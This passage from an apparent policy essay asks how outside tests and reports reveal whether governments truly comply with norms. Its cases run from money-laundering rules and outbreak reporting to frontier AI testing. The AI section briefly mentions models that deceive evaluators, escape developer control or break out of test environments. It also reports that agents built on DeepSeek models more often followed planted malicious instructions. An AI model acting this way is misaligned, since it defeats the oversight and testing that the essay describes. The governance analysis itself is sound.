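
Ludvik reads the near absence of ethics as evidence that few policymakers shared a taboo. He also thinks about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions are debatable and complains that readers learn too little about the scenarios. For example, players in a "Poland crisis" could be expected not to use nuclear weapons while Soviet troops put down a revolt, since NATO had not intervened in Hungary in 1956. The designers of another game tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still did not see how the weapons could deter further attack.

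Counting moral words in wargames may miss moral choices, as it may in the minutes of real meetings. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of wargames at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, points out that many people there had fled or lived through the Second World War and that few took nuclear weapons lightly.

Unspoken objections can only partly explain why ethics appears in just 12% of these games, though. Suppose again that an official who holds the norm voices a moral objection 40% of the time. If three players in a game hold it and speak up independently, at least one will object 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). So either few players held the norm, or something about the setting kept nearly all of them quiet together. Records that summarise a long discussion may also have left out an occasional moral remark.

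Ludvik notes that officials were much more cautious than the Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. The gap between elites and the public may therefore predate the surveys that measure it, and it is a good reason not to infer a president's views from a public opinion poll.

### Can the surveys and the archives both be right?

The answer depends on what "taboo" means. If it means that most Americans find nuclear use unthinkable, the surveys refute it about as clearly as surveys can. But much of Tannenwald's argument concerns leaders who, like Eisenhower, expected others to condemn them. Players in the wargames also often cited reputation, and a leader can care about reputation without sharing the public's horror or even judging it correctly.

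Schwartz quotes a 1950 American policy paper, NSC 68, which predicted that the American people would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that a larger share of people abroad, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that it was just. A president who expected such doubts had a reason to hold back, and this expectation could have restrained him even if it was wrong, as long as nobody corrected it. The experiment on British and American officials suggests that correcting it now would have some effect, and that surveys showing high public support for nuclear strikes could weaken restraint if leaders read them.

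Survey respondents also decide alone, within minutes, and with no lives at stake. Sagan and Valentino argue that this makes their test conservative, because a questionnaire cannot recreate the urgency and anger of 1945. But real wars also bring photographs of burned children, protests and calls from allies, which might reduce support for a nuclear strike. The results also partly fit what Tannenwald told Washington Monthly, that the most important restraint is that people think of nuclear weapons as different from conventional ones. Respondents who avoided the nuclear strike when a conventional one was equally likely to succeed evidently made that distinction.

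### Hiding an answer in a list

All these studies ask people directly, so respondents can still say what looks good rather than what they believe. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing which statements they accept. Researchers randomly assign respondents to two groups. One group sees, say, four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive fifth. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who accept the fifth statement.

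In an invented example, 1,000 officials take part, 500 in each group, and the fifth statement is "In an emergency, my country should ignore the ban on torture if nobody could find out." Officials in the control group agree with an average of 1.9 statements, and those in the treatment group with 2.2. The treatment group therefore agrees with 150 more statements in total (1,100 against 950). The difference must come from the fifth statement, so about 30% of officials (150/500) hold the hidden view. If only 12% admit to it when asked directly, about 18% of officials gave an answer for show.

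The estimate is sound only if the fifth statement does not change how people answer the other four, and if they report their count honestly. The method also fails to hide the answer of anyone who agrees with all five, since a count of five reveals it. Researchers therefore try to include at least one statement that almost everybody rejects.

This privacy makes the estimates much less precise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the 30% estimate above has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way. With 50 legislators in each group, the margin would be 39 points, which is too wide to be useful. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 1,540 respondents, more than twice the membership of the House of Commons. List experiments therefore suit large publics and bureaucracies much better than the small elites whose beliefs matter most here.

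Even a perfect list experiment corrects only for answers that people give to please or mislead the questioner. An official who is only playing a role may have no hidden view to report. An official who absorbed a norm from her peers and one who was persuaded by an argument will both endorse it in secret, so the experiment cannot distinguish acculturation from persuasion. It also does not show how either would act if the norm conflicted with their interests.

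### From answers to policy

Officials are hard to recruit for surveys. *Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons*, by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco, compared about 2,000 German citizens with only about 100 members of the Bundestag, so even a simple percentage for the members could be off by ten points. The officials who respond may also be unusually interested in foreign affairs. Government employees are easier to recruit, but most of them will never advise a minister on a treaty or a nuclear strike.

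Respondents also do not bear the consequences of hypothetical choices. A legislator who says she would arrest a visiting president even if her country lost foreign aid does not put any aid at risk by saying so, whereas some of the governments that refused the American request over the International Criminal Court did lose aid. Her answer is useful mainly when researchers compare it with answers to a slightly different question, because some of the exaggeration should then cancel out.

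A state's policy also need not follow the average opinion of its politicians. If the German politicians who feel bound by international law sit mostly in opposition, their sense of obligation may have little effect on policy. The use of nuclear weapons is the extreme case, since an American president can order it without the approval of Congress or the cabinet.

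## Inspections, self-reports and incident notification in other fields

Ritual compliance is easiest to measure when states are expected to test something, publish the results or report accidents. An outsider can sometimes run the same test, or learn of the accident from another source, and compare the findings with the government's account. The comparison shows whether the government's conduct matches its reports, but it doesn't explain why they match or differ.

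### Laws and results in financial crime

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Since 2013 FATF and its regional partners have given each country two sets of ratings. Assessors, mostly officials from other countries, rate how well the country's laws meet each of FATF's 40 Recommendations, from non-compliant to compliant. They also visit the country and rate 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers, from low to high effectiveness. A country that has the required laws but no convictions can therefore rate well for its laws and poorly on that outcome.

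According to FATF, 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its Recommendations in their laws and regulations by April 2022. CoinGeek, a trade news site, put the 2012 figure at 36% and the 2022 figure for effectiveness at 21%. Vixio's *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* reported that 52% of countries had the necessary laws on identifying who really owns a company, and that 9% met the standard for effectiveness. AML Intelligence's *Majority of countries deficient in countering terrorist financing, FATF reports warns* (2025) reported that 69% of jurisdictions had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and securing convictions for terrorist financing.

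FATF has since started a new round of evaluations that gives more weight to results. Its table of 26 May 2026 lists seven jurisdictions (FATF 2026). On the first six outcomes, 24 of their 42 ratings are high or substantial, 18 are moderate and none is low. Seven jurisdictions are too few to show a worldwide improvement, but they do show how far ratings for technical compliance and for results can diverge. FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) describes Belgium's system as "technically largely aligned" with the Recommendations, yet Belgium received a moderate rating on five of the six outcomes. Malaysia had reached at least "largely compliant" on all 40 Recommendations, as FinTech Global's *Malaysia’s AML reforms under the FATF spotlight in 2025* reported, but still had trouble turning investigations into convictions.

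The gap can reflect lag rather than ritual compliance. Some of Malaysia's rules on company ownership were too new to judge, and a money-laundering case can take years to reach court. If lag explains the gap, it should narrow as the laws age. FATF's assessors are also imperfect judges, because they arrive on an agreed date and rely heavily on what their hosts show them. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) quote David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, who said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate" and too often became a tick-box process.

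### Asking for an untraceable company

A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account and so hide the money of whoever controls it. FATF's rules require that the company be traceable to this person, its beneficial owner. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms that sell shell companies comply.

The researchers found firms through internet searches and emailed them in 2010 and 2011, posing as 21 invented consultants of various nationalities. Each consultant said he wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential, then asked the price and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers approached each firm twice, at least three months apart. They counted a firm as compliant if it required a certified copy of an identity document, partially compliant if it required an uncertified one, and non-compliant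 if it would set up the company without any. The firms did not know that anyone was studying them, so their replies are rare evidence of how firms behave when they don't think they are being monitored.

| Reply | Approaches | Share of all approaches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,365 | 61% |
| Refusal | 747 | 10% |
| Required identity documents, certified or not | 1,418 | 20% |
| Offered a company without identity documents | 616 | 9% |

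Among firms that replied, 22% asked for no identification. Surprisingly, untraceable companies were easiest to obtain in the rich democracies of the OECD, which had done most to write the rule. A customer would have had to approach about 10 firms there to get one, compared with about 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in offshore financial centres.

The ranking depends heavily on what counts as compliance, as the American results show. This measure counts silence as compliance, since the customer does not get a company, and 78% of the approaches to American firms received no reply. American firms therefore did only slightly worse than the rest, offering an untraceable company in 9.1% of approaches, compared with 8.2% elsewhere. But many probably ignored the emails because they did not serve foreigners. Of the replies from American firms, 42% offered an untraceable company, compared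 with 16% of replies from other countries.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) also varied the emails at random. They report in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that offering to pay a premium reduced compliance. Signs that the customer might be corrupt made firms less likely to reply, but also less likely to comply. Mentioning international law had no significant effect, though a reminder should have helped if the firms had held the norm and merely forgotten it.

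The good results offshore are not strong evidence of belief either, because rich countries and international organisations had pressed offshore centres to tighten their laws. Findley, Gullo and colleagues think this pressure probably explains much of the improvement. The American failure was not necessarily hypocrisy by the officials who promoted the rule abroad, since states such as Delaware and Wyoming register companies and earn fees from doing so. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

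Findley and colleagues tested whether better laws went with better conduct by comparing the results with a database of financial regulation in 61 jurisdictions between 1990 and 2015. By 2015 even the worst jurisdictions had stricter laws than most of the best had in 1990. Differences in the strength of the laws in 2010 account for only about a sixth of the differences in firms' compliance (r² = 0.17), though Findley and colleagues describe the relationship as relatively strong.

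They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. The share of approaches that produced an untraceable company rose from 8.7% to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The firms were different, so the decline may not be real, but the results showed no improvement after a decade of new rules. Britain had meanwhile opened a public register of beneficial owners without checking the entries, one of which gave the owner's name as Jesus Christ and his country of residence as "Heaven".

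### Telling the world about an outbreak

Governments have a reason to hide disease outbreaks, because other countries may stop buying their goods or admitting their citizens. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, are meant to remove this reason. They require governments to report outbreaks promptly and forbid other governments from responding with needless restrictions on travel and trade.

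Under the version of the International Health Regulations in force since June 2007, a government has 48 hours to assess a worrying event and another 24 to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) if it qualifies. The government considers whether the event is serious, is unusual, could spread abroad, or could lead to travel or trade restrictions. It must notify the WHO if at least two of these are true, and must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox. The WHO may also ask a government to verify a rumour, and may warn other states if the government does not cooperate and the danger is great enough.

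By the 1980s, the previous rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the WHO could not publicise an outbreak without the government's confirmation. The outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) exposed these limits. Ge (2025) recounts in *Empowered by Information* that on 27 November 2002 a monitoring system alerted the WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China, and that the Chinese government dismissed the WHO's request for information. China confirmed an outbreak only after a second request in February 2003, and the WHO issued a global alert on 12 March.

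In *Disease Diplomacy*, Davies, Kamradt-Scott and Rushton (2015) use Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle to argue that SARS produced a norm cascade and that most governments soon accepted a duty to report outbreaks. Their best evidence is that when bird flu spread through Asia, the vast majority of affected states reported it promptly, before the new regulations legally required them to. Most governments also reported cases during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Some African governments did not, although the virus was probably circulating there. Davies and colleagues attribute this more to a lack of laboratories than to unwillingness.

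Davies and colleagues conclude that restraint towards countries that report outbreaks was much less established than reporting itself, and that even reporting was not yet taken for granted. In 2009 some states banned pork, which does not transmit swine flu, and quarantined travellers with Mexican citizenship. Worsnop (2016), in *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations*, counts 47 states that imposed barriers against the WHO's advice, and argues that governments used them to protect themselves politically at home.

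### Reporting because concealment no longer works

Ge explains the improvement in reporting without assuming any change of belief. In Ge's model, a severe outbreak does damage of 1 to the country where it starts. If other countries learn of it, they send help that removes m of the damage but impose bans that add b, so the country's total loss is 1 − m + b. Countries with close ties to the affected country send more help and impose fewer bans, because its losses hurt them too. The closeness of those ties is α, and γ and λ measure how burdensome it is for other countries to send help and impose bans. For an outbreak that others know to be severe, Ge derives m = (1 + α)/γ and b = (1 − α)/λ.

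A government gains from reporting only if m is greater than b, which means α must exceed (γ − λ)/(γ + λ). With the invented values γ = 4 and λ = 2, this threshold is one third.

| | Isolated state (α = 0.1) | Well-connected state (α = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Help received | 0.275 | 0.40 |
| Harm from bans | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Loss if it reports | 1.175 | 0.80 |
| Loss if it conceals and the WHO is silent | 1 | 1 |
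| Loss if it conceals and the WHO publishes | A little over 1.175 | A little over 0.80 |

The well-connected state reports the outbreak under either set of rules. The isolated state conceals it if the WHO will keep quiet, but reports it if it expects the WHO to publish anyway, because a government caught hiding an outbreak also loses some reputation.

As the model predicts, Ge finds that reporting rose after the reform among states politically distant from the United States and its allies, but not in the same way among states distant from China or Russia. If ministers everywhere had come to believe in openness, the increase should not have depended on their countries' political alignment. However, Ge measures reporting by the number of outbreak bulletins the WHO published, and the reform gave the WHO more freedom to publish. The bird flu reports also came before the new powers took effect,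 which favours Davies and colleagues' explanation, although by then every government had seen the WHO go public about SARS.

Other studies also point to both motive and capacity. Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, used data on the timeliness of reports from 1996 to 2014 and found that unwillingness to report caused delays, as did inability. Better laboratories alone may therefore not be enough to prevent delays. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* links the internet and a free press to quicker reporting. Journalists may make officials more honest, or may already have published what officials would otherwise hide.

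### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The next day the WHO asked the Chinese government to verify it, and it received information on 3 January. That was much faster than with SARS, which China first reported 87 days after the date it later gave for the start of the outbreak. The earliest known COVID-19 patients had fallen ill in December.

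But the early notice left out much of what other countries needed to know. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but no sequence became public until 11 January, when a colleague of the Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen posted one. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day. Wuhan police had already reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned other doctors about the disease. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

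Some of the delay may have arisen locally. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, based on the experiences of field epidemiologists, describes political and bureaucratic obstacles below national level, as well as shortages of staff and tests. So even a health minister who believes in prompt reporting may hear of an outbreak late. But fear at local level cannot explain why a laboratory was closed after its data were already public, or why national officials withheld information they had.

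South Africa followed the norm when its scientists announced the Omicron variant on 25 November 2021, but within days Britain, the United States and the European Union had restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government complained that this punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) points to unintended effects of giving states information, rather than cheap talk or shallow commitments, to explain the regulations' failure. This fits Ge's assumption that news of an outbreak brings bans as well as help.

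### Governments marking their own work

The regulations also require governments to report every year on their capacity to detect and handle outbreaks. They score themselves from 1 to 5 on items such as laboratories and surveillance. Since 2016 they have been able to invite a joint external evaluation, in which foreign and domestic experts score many of the same items.

*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,445 pairs of scores from 93 states that had both a self-assessment and an external evaluation in the same year. On a 100-point scale, where one level of the original scoring equals 20 points, the self-assessments were 13 points higher on average. The gap was 11 points in both high-income and low-income countries, so poverty does not explain it. It fell from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 6 in 2022–2023.

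Governments may have become more candid, particularly as they now expect somebody to compare their self-reported scores with the external ones. The definitions also became clearer and more alike, which would narrow the gap between the scores without any change in candour. The external evaluations are only partly external, because the host country takes part and they are voluntary, so a government confident of a good result has more reason to volunteer. Bishowkarma and colleagues, who work for the WHO, acknowledge that studies found no clear link between either score and how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. The two scores can therefore agree and still be poor guides to what a health ministry will do.

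The World Health Assembly amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for the states that had not rejected them. The United States had rejected them that July. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to have a national authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. They also set up a mechanism to help poorer countries find money, which addresses the capacity problem, and a committee to oversee implementation by assisting states rather than punishing them. The WHO still cannot inspect an outbreak site without the government's consent, so the amendments did little about a state that is able to report and chooses not to.

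### Weapons declarations and the Soviet case

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed instead to exchange declarations known as confidence-building measures. The forms, due each April, cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws, vaccine factories and any offensive work since 1946. Until about 2020 fewer than half the members filed them in a typical year, but the share has since risen to a little over half of about 185 states. Many forms contain little more than a statement that the government has nothing to declare, and many members let only other governments read theirs.

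Nobody routinely checks the contents of the declarations. The Soviet Union filed them from the first round in 1987 while running the largest germ-weapons programme ever known. Western governments learned its scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989. Russia did not declare that the programme had existed until 1992. In 1988, a researcher who used filing as a sign of compliance would have ranked the Soviet Union above most members of the treaty, including many that had never worked on germ weapons but had not filed.

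Independent evidence can emerge without inspectors, but it may take years. In 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. More than a decade later, after the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian scientists worked out where the victims had been on the day of the suspected release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, which was convincing evidence that the anthrax came from there.

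### Accidents that cross borders

Radioactive fallout is much easier to detect from abroad. The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had found radioactive particles on their shoes and Sweden had demanded an explanation. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify "forthwith" the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any country that may be affected, and to give the time, place and nature of the accident.

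The duty to notify applies when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another state. The government that had the accident is the first to judge whether this is so. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Scientists later used the measurements to trace it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, Mayak. Russia denied that there had been an accident there and never notified anyone of one. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to be dangerous, so even if the release came from Mayak, Russia could argue that the convention did not apply. The monitoring showed that someone had released the metal, but it could not settle whether the convention's vaguely worded duty applied.

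### Peer review on human rights

In the Universal Periodic Review, governments review the human rights record of each member of the United Nations about every four and a half years. The state under review first submits a report on itself. UN staff add a summary of findings by the UN's own experts and another of submissions from campaigners and other outsiders. The state's delegation then spends three and a half hours in Geneva answering other governments, any of which may make recommendations. Three governments, chosen by lot, help to compile these. The state under review says which recommendations it supports and which it "notes", a polite way of refusing them. A few months later the Human Rights Council adopts the outcome at a meeting where campaigners may speak. The next review is supposed to begin with what the state has done since.

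For years almost every state attended its review, so attendance was no guide to what states believed. The notable exceptions were Israel, which missed its scheduled review in January 2013 but attended later that year, and the United States, which did not attend its review in November 2025.

Governments accept roughly three quarters of the recommendations they receive. The political scientist Edward McMahon sorted recommendations by how much action they required and found that states accepted vague ones far more readily than specific ones. A government can therefore raise its acceptance rate by having friendly states recommend that it "continue its efforts". Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten (2018) found that states were more likely to accept criticism from allies, but that governments were also more lenient towards their allies, so the reviewers best placed to change a government's conduct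 may be the least inclined to try.

UPR Info (2014) asked governments, campaigners and others what had happened midway between Universal Periodic Reviews, and found that about 48% of recommendations had led to some action. "Some action" can mean a new committee, and some governments would have acted anyway. No inspection settles the matter when a ministry claims progress and a campaigner denies it. Accepting a recommendation is by itself about as informative as ratifying another treaty, but acceptance followed by a specific, dated change that campaigners confirm is decent evidence of compliance.

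### Designs that expose performance

The shell-company emails are the best independent test among these cases because the senders tried to obtain what the rule forbids and could cheaply repeat the attempt thousands of times. If 9% of approaches in a country would produce an untraceable company, 20 independent emails have an 85% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.91²⁰). If the rate is 4%, the chance is only 56%, so finding none in a small test is weak evidence of compliance. Repeated tests also need new disguises, or firms will learn to recognise the tester.

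Advance notice gives a government time to hide evidence. In 2003 Iran did not let IAEA inspectors take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, until August, after it had substantially altered the building. Because uranium is hard to scrub away, the samples still contained enriched particles, and Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. Beatings and missing records leave fewer traces, which is why an optional protocol to the Convention against Torture lets a UN committee visit places of detention and interview prisoners in private. Its members may visit a prison without warning, although the government usually knows that they are in the country. In 2017 the committee suspended its visit to Rwanda, citing obstruction and fear that people it had interviewed would face reprisals. Rwanda had joined the protocol voluntarily, which looked like a strong sign of commitment,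 but the obstruction revealed more about that commitment than joining did.

Inspectors and foreign governments also depend on people inside the country who are willing to talk. Cao Shunli, a Chinese activist, campaigned for ordinary citizens to have a say in China's report to the Universal Periodic Review. In September 2013 officers detained her at Beijing airport as she was leaving for Geneva. She became gravely ill in custody and died the following March. China's review went ahead on schedule. When a procedure relies on campaigners' evidence, a government that frightens them into silence will make its country look better.

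Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. If they report within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. States that report outbreaks have no comparable protection, and many countries restricted travel from South Africa after it reported the Omicron variant in 2021.

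Protecting those who report can make a report weaker evidence of conviction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 states believe in reporting and the rest do not. If reporting leads to bans, 60% of the believers and 10% of the others report, which yields 250 reports, 72% of them from believers. If those who report are protected, 90% of the believers and 80% of the others do so. The total rises to 830 reports, a great gain for safety, but only 33% of them come from believers.

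## What governments have promised and done on frontier AI

Governments have begun to discuss similar duties for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. These duties come from summit declarations, a few laws and some voluntary promises, not from a treaty. Together, these sources point to three emerging norms.

The testing norm requires someone to find out, before a model is released, whether it could break into computer networks, escape its developer's control or help a terrorist make a pathogen. The disclosure norm requires the developer to publish how it tested the model and what it found, in enough detail for an outsider to dispute the findings. The reporting norm requires whoever discovers a serious incident to tell the authorities, and any country affected, soon enough for them to act. An example would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks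 online by itself, breaking into a hospital's computers.

Companies build the models, so most of the testing and reporting falls to them. A government complies by requiring and checking this work, running its own tests and sharing what it learns with other governments. A government that does none of this can still praise all three norms without breaking any identifiable rule.

### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that developers of the most powerful models have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. The next day a much smaller group of governments, without China, supported a more demanding text, agreeing with several companies that governments should take part in testing models before and after release.

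Ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised in Seoul in May 2024 to work on thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. China attended but did not sign. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI with little about testing. About 60 countries signed, but the United States and Britain declined. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity and neglected national security.

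More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, whose commitments are voluntary and undemanding. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI altogether.

| Summit text | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
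| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, 2025 | Declined | Declined | Signed | Signed |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The United States, Britain and China each signed three of the four texts, so counting signatures does not distinguish them. Their refusals are a little more informative. Britain was funding one of the world's largest government testing institutes when it refused to sign in Paris, so its refusal is poor evidence that it had become less interested in testing. The United States refused three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, when the officials who had signed in Seoul had left. China did not sign the text with the most content on severe risks, possibly because it disliked that content. It had also been left out of the leaders' session in Seoul the day before, and a government may not want to sign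 a meeting's minor document after being left out of the major one.

### Laws in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025, its heaviest duties for general-purpose models have applied to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. The developer must evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. A company that signs the code sends the AI Office a report on its tests by the time the model goes on sale, but the public sees at most a summary.

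For a year the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored these duties. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to request documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An information request comes early in this sequence and commits the Commission to very little. A company with good lawyers can answer it with a well-drafted file, much as a foreign ministry can answer the UN committee on torture. We would learn more if the Commission tested a model and found a danger that the developer's report had left out. A large fine would also be informative, because the EU would be enforcing the norm at some risk to its trade. Most of the companies that might be fined are American, and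 in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies.

The American federal government has moved the other way. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this alone because the duty rested only on an executive order. Koh's distinction between political and legal internalisation fits this case well, since Biden's officials may have held the norm sincerely without getting it into a statute.

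Individual American states have filled part of the gap. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must also notify the state's emergency office of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A similar New York law, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, takes effect in January 2027. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required annual independent audits, and the current law, which he signed a year later, only requires companies to say how far they used outside evaluators.

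These state laws are hard to use as evidence that the United States accepts the reporting norm. California cannot conduct foreign policy, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But most of the leading American developers are based in California, so its law reaches much of the industry even if the president opposes it.

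On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence", the term his administration prefers to artificial intelligence and often shortens to SI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. No court can enforce the accord, and the government gave up almost nothing by signing it. It could still matter if the auditors publish their findings, because outsiders could then compare a clean audit with any later failures.

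In July 2024, Britain's new government said it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, it had not introduced such a bill in Parliament.

### Who does the testing

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. It employs more than 100 technical staff, many of whom could earn far more at the companies whose models they test. The United States set up a counterpart at about the same time, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, agreed to give the American institute access to new models before and after release. The British and American institutes tested an Anthropic model together that autumn and published the results.

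Both governments later dropped the word "safety" from their institute's name. Renaming an institute takes very little effort, so it is weak evidence of a change in commitment, although commentators made much of it. It is more useful to know whether the staff stayed, whether they still see models early enough for a bad result to delay a release, and whether they publish bad results.

The institutes' main weakness is access, because neither can force a company to hand over a model and each depends on the goodwill of the companies it examines. FATF's assessors have a similar problem when they rely on what a country shows them, but a country cannot easily refuse a FATF evaluation, whereas a company could stop inviting the testers. The EU's AI Office can now compel access, but it needs the same scarce specialists as everyone else and also has a statute to administer.

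China announced its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities and institutes rather than a single laboratory with its own testers, so its capacity is hard to judge from abroad.

Money and staff are better evidence than declarations that a government has internalised a norm, if only because the finance ministry has to forgo other spending to provide them. The engineers hired to test AI models will probably also defend that testing inside government, as ecologists defended pollution control in the Mediterranean agencies Haas studied.

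A government can sometimes test a foreign model without permission. Several Chinese companies release their models' weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, so anyone can download and run them. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them. CAISI is an agency of a rival government and had reason to welcome that result. But because the weights are public, a laboratory in Brazil or Norway could repeat the test, which is not possible with most confidential assessments.

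### China's guidance and China's rules

On paper, Chinese officials now worry about much the same dangers as the American laboratories. The third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from the national standards committee TC260, lists the risks that models will improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. TC260 also asks developers to check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express, and it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to observe training.

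China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, binding since August 2023, apply when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China. Some services need a security assessment and an official filing before launch, and regulators may inspect the training data and algorithms. Unlike the Trump administration, the Chinese government can therefore stop a model from reaching the public.

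It is less clear that this power serves the testing norm as other governments understand it. The technical standard that companies have used for these assessments lists 31 risks, most of which concern what a model says, from subversion to discrimination. A Chinese regulator who rejects a chatbot because it discusses Tiananmen Square is making a serious effort to enforce a rule, but we cannot infer from the refusal whether he cares if models can design a virus. Strict enforcement of the Interim Measures should therefore count as little evidence that China takes frontier risks seriously, unless the assessments test for them.

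The rules also have gaps. They do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, and Zhao notes that releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service. These gaps matter most for the dangers the framework describes, because a model can deceive its evaluators before it is released to the public.

Chinese officials are at least still working on the subject. In July 2026, TC260 published a practice guide on deploying AI agents securely, and on 18 September it began consulting on another about developing them. Neither guide has legal force. If parts of the framework become binding and make Chinese companies delay profitable models, that will be much better evidence of internalisation than there is now.

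### A channel for incidents

The American and Chinese governments had few formal ways to discuss AI accidents until the autumn of 2026. On 20 September the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and said afterwards that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) that Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues.

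CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced a channel for AI incidents at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. The Chinese foreign ministry also announced a regular "China-US AI Dialogue", which will next meet in November. The White House described much the same outcome but called the technology "SI" and said the two leaders had agreed on that wording.

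The wording is trivial in itself, but it helps check how far one side's account of an agreement can be trusted. China kept "AI" in its own name for the dialogue, and two months later its state media still used "AI" when reporting Xi's words to Trump. Either the agreement meant less to Beijing than the White House believed, or the two sides had not agreed on much.

The details the two sides left out of the channel matter more. Stephen Wu, an investment-fund founder, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end. A stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent or a market crash might or might not qualify. The nuclear accident convention has a definition, yet Russia could still argue that the 2017 ruthenium release fell outside it. If the channel has no definition, a government could keep quiet about an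 accident without having to make such an argument.

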